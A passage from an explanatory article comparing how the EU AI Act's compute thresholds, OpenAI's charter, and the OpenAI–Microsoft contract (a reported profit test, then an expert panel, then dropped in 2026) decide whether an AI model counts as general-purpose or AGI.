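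| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model without a wide range of abilities | 10²² | No | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Model that only generates music, including sung lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, too narrow |
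| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |

Whether the transcription and music models count as general depends on what they can do, which the threshold was supposed to make easier to judge. The guidelines don't explain how to count tasks, so a model that transcribes court hearings, telephone calls and songs in fifty languages could be counted as doing one task or many.

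The Commission based the threshold on another of the Act's recitals, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Its draft had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft presumed a model above that threshold to be general-purpose unless its developer could show otherwise. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the models below 10²³ FLOP in its sample, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

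A model with more parameters can still take less compute to train. One existing model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

### What compute can and cannot show

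Training compute has advantages for a regulator. Developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so they can usually tell whether a model will exceed the threshold before it can be tested. A small company can do the calculation without paying for an evaluation. Using compute also avoids the risk of test questions leaking into the training data.

Whether a model crosses the compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP can be hard for an outsider to verify. A company can estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one image model in the Commission's guidelines, 200,000 chip-hours at 300 trillion operations a second and 50% of peak speed gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with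 an error of up to 30%. An outsider would need the company's records to check an estimate, and the Commission has the power to request them.

A more serious weakness is that compute measures neither range nor skill. A developer can spend 10²⁴ FLOP on a model that only plays chess, or waste it on poor data. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and they don't have to count the compute used to train the large model. The small model may therefore gain many abilities while staying below the threshold. As training methods improve, more models will probably combine many abilities with compute below the threshold, even without distillation.

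The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may take benchmarks into account later. For now, compute is a defensible way to decide who has to look more closely at their duties. If the threshold wrongly includes a model, the company can argue for an exception, and the mistake usually just creates unnecessary paperwork. This reasoning does not justify a scientific claim that a model is general because it used 10²³ FLOP.

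The Act also uses compute to identify models with "systemic risk", whose developers have additional safety duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can contest this with evidence that includes benchmark results.

### When a modified model has a new provider

If the original developer retrains a model, the guidelines still treat it as the same model throughout its life, starting from the large training run that gave it its general abilities. This rule is much looser than architectural stability, because test scores from before and after the retraining could differ greatly.

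Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. A company becomes a provider if it uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training, but not if it uses 5 × 10²³.

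If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Without systemic risk, the threshold in this example would drop from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the company that used 5 × 10²³ FLOP would become a provider only because it lacked this information.

The Commission uses a fraction because the same extra data takes more compute to process with a larger model. It chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but it offers no measurements to support this. A much smaller modification could still matter, for example if it taught the model to use tools. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

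The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the same thresholds in April 2026 and described the criterion for general-purpose models as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Many questions may be settled before any case reaches the court. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when companies do not comply voluntarily.

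### From economically valuable work to $100 billion

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, shares the strengths and weaknesses of any test based on paid work. It also leaves "most" undefined. If AI outperformed people in jobs that accounted for 60% of wages but only 40% of working hours, it would meet the definition if work were measured by wages but not if it were measured by hours. The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system has to do all this work or whether a collection of specialized systems would be enough.

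This vagueness became a commercial problem after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the companies' agreements handled it. OpenAI initially spoke of licensing "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

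In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and the agreement itself was not public. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) instead describes the clause as using the charter's definition. Both accounts could be right if the contract defined AGI in the charter's words and used profit to decide when OpenAI had reached it.

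Profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do, so a company that gave away a fully general system would never earn $100 billion from it. Suppose a company has 500 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and annual costs of $100 billion. It makes a profit of $20 billion a year and reaches a total of $100 billion in five years. If a competitor forces the price down to $17, annual profit falls to $2 billion, and the company needs 50 years to reach the same total with the same system.

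The reported wording, "ability to generate", makes the test even harder to apply. Somebody would have to forecast what a company's systems could earn over an unspecified period, because its accounts only show what it has already earned.

The threshold makes more sense as a commercial term. It would have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and cutting Microsoft off before OpenAI's investors could expect their full return. Because it is a condition about repayment, it shouldn't be read as a measurement of intelligence.

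### The panel and its six months

In October 2025 the companies announced a different procedure, in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would then verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

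The agreement also set limits on compute, which would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. The companies planned to ask experts about AGI, but they still wanted a numerical limit for the period before the experts had ruled.

A panel has advantages over a profit threshold because its members can examine what a system does, question the developer and use tests that did not exist when the companies signed the contract. But they would still have had to choose the tasks, the tools and the human comparison group. The announcement did not name the members, say how the companies would pick them or give any criteria. Two panels could have examined the same system and reached opposite verdicts, as the two teams did with Marten. Unless a panel publishes its criteria and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether verdicts differ because of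 the systems or because of the experts.

OpenAI also controlled the timing, because the panel was to verify a declaration that only OpenAI could make. The companies had opposite financial interests in the outcome. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion, for example, a 20% share would be worth $10 billion a year to whichever company prevailed.

A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition and the procedure unchanged, but the companies abandoned both on 27 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. A person familiar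 with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

### Who decides, and who can influence the answer

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | How a developer can influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU criterion | The company first, then the Commission and possibly the Court of Justice | Training compute and type of output, then range of tasks in exceptional cases | Stay below the threshold, use distillation, or argue that the model is narrow |
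| Reported profit threshold | Not public | Actual or forecast profits | Change prices, spending or forecasts |
| Expert panel | OpenAI, then the panel | Not specified in the announcement | Choose when to declare AGI and which results to present |
| Terms since April 2026 | Nobody | Calendar dates | None |

The AI Act and the old agreement give companies opposite incentives. The Act imposes duties on developers of general models, so a developer may gain from presenting its model as narrow. Under the agreement, AGI would have freed OpenAI from payments, so OpenAI had a reason to present its systems as general. A company could in principle make both arguments about the same model, since the Act's standard is so much lower, and neither argument would be good evidence of what the model can do.

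The EU criterion is the hardest of the three tests to manipulate without leaving a trace, because a company must be able to explain how it estimated a physical quantity. The panel could have looked at much more relevant evidence, but its verdict would have depended on choices the companies had not made public. The profit threshold was weak evidence of ability, and OpenAI could influence its profit through ordinary business decisions.

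OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the question because they mainly needed to know when payments and rights would end, and a date settles that better than any test of intelligence. The EU can't replace its criterion with a date because it has to keep deciding which new models its rules cover.
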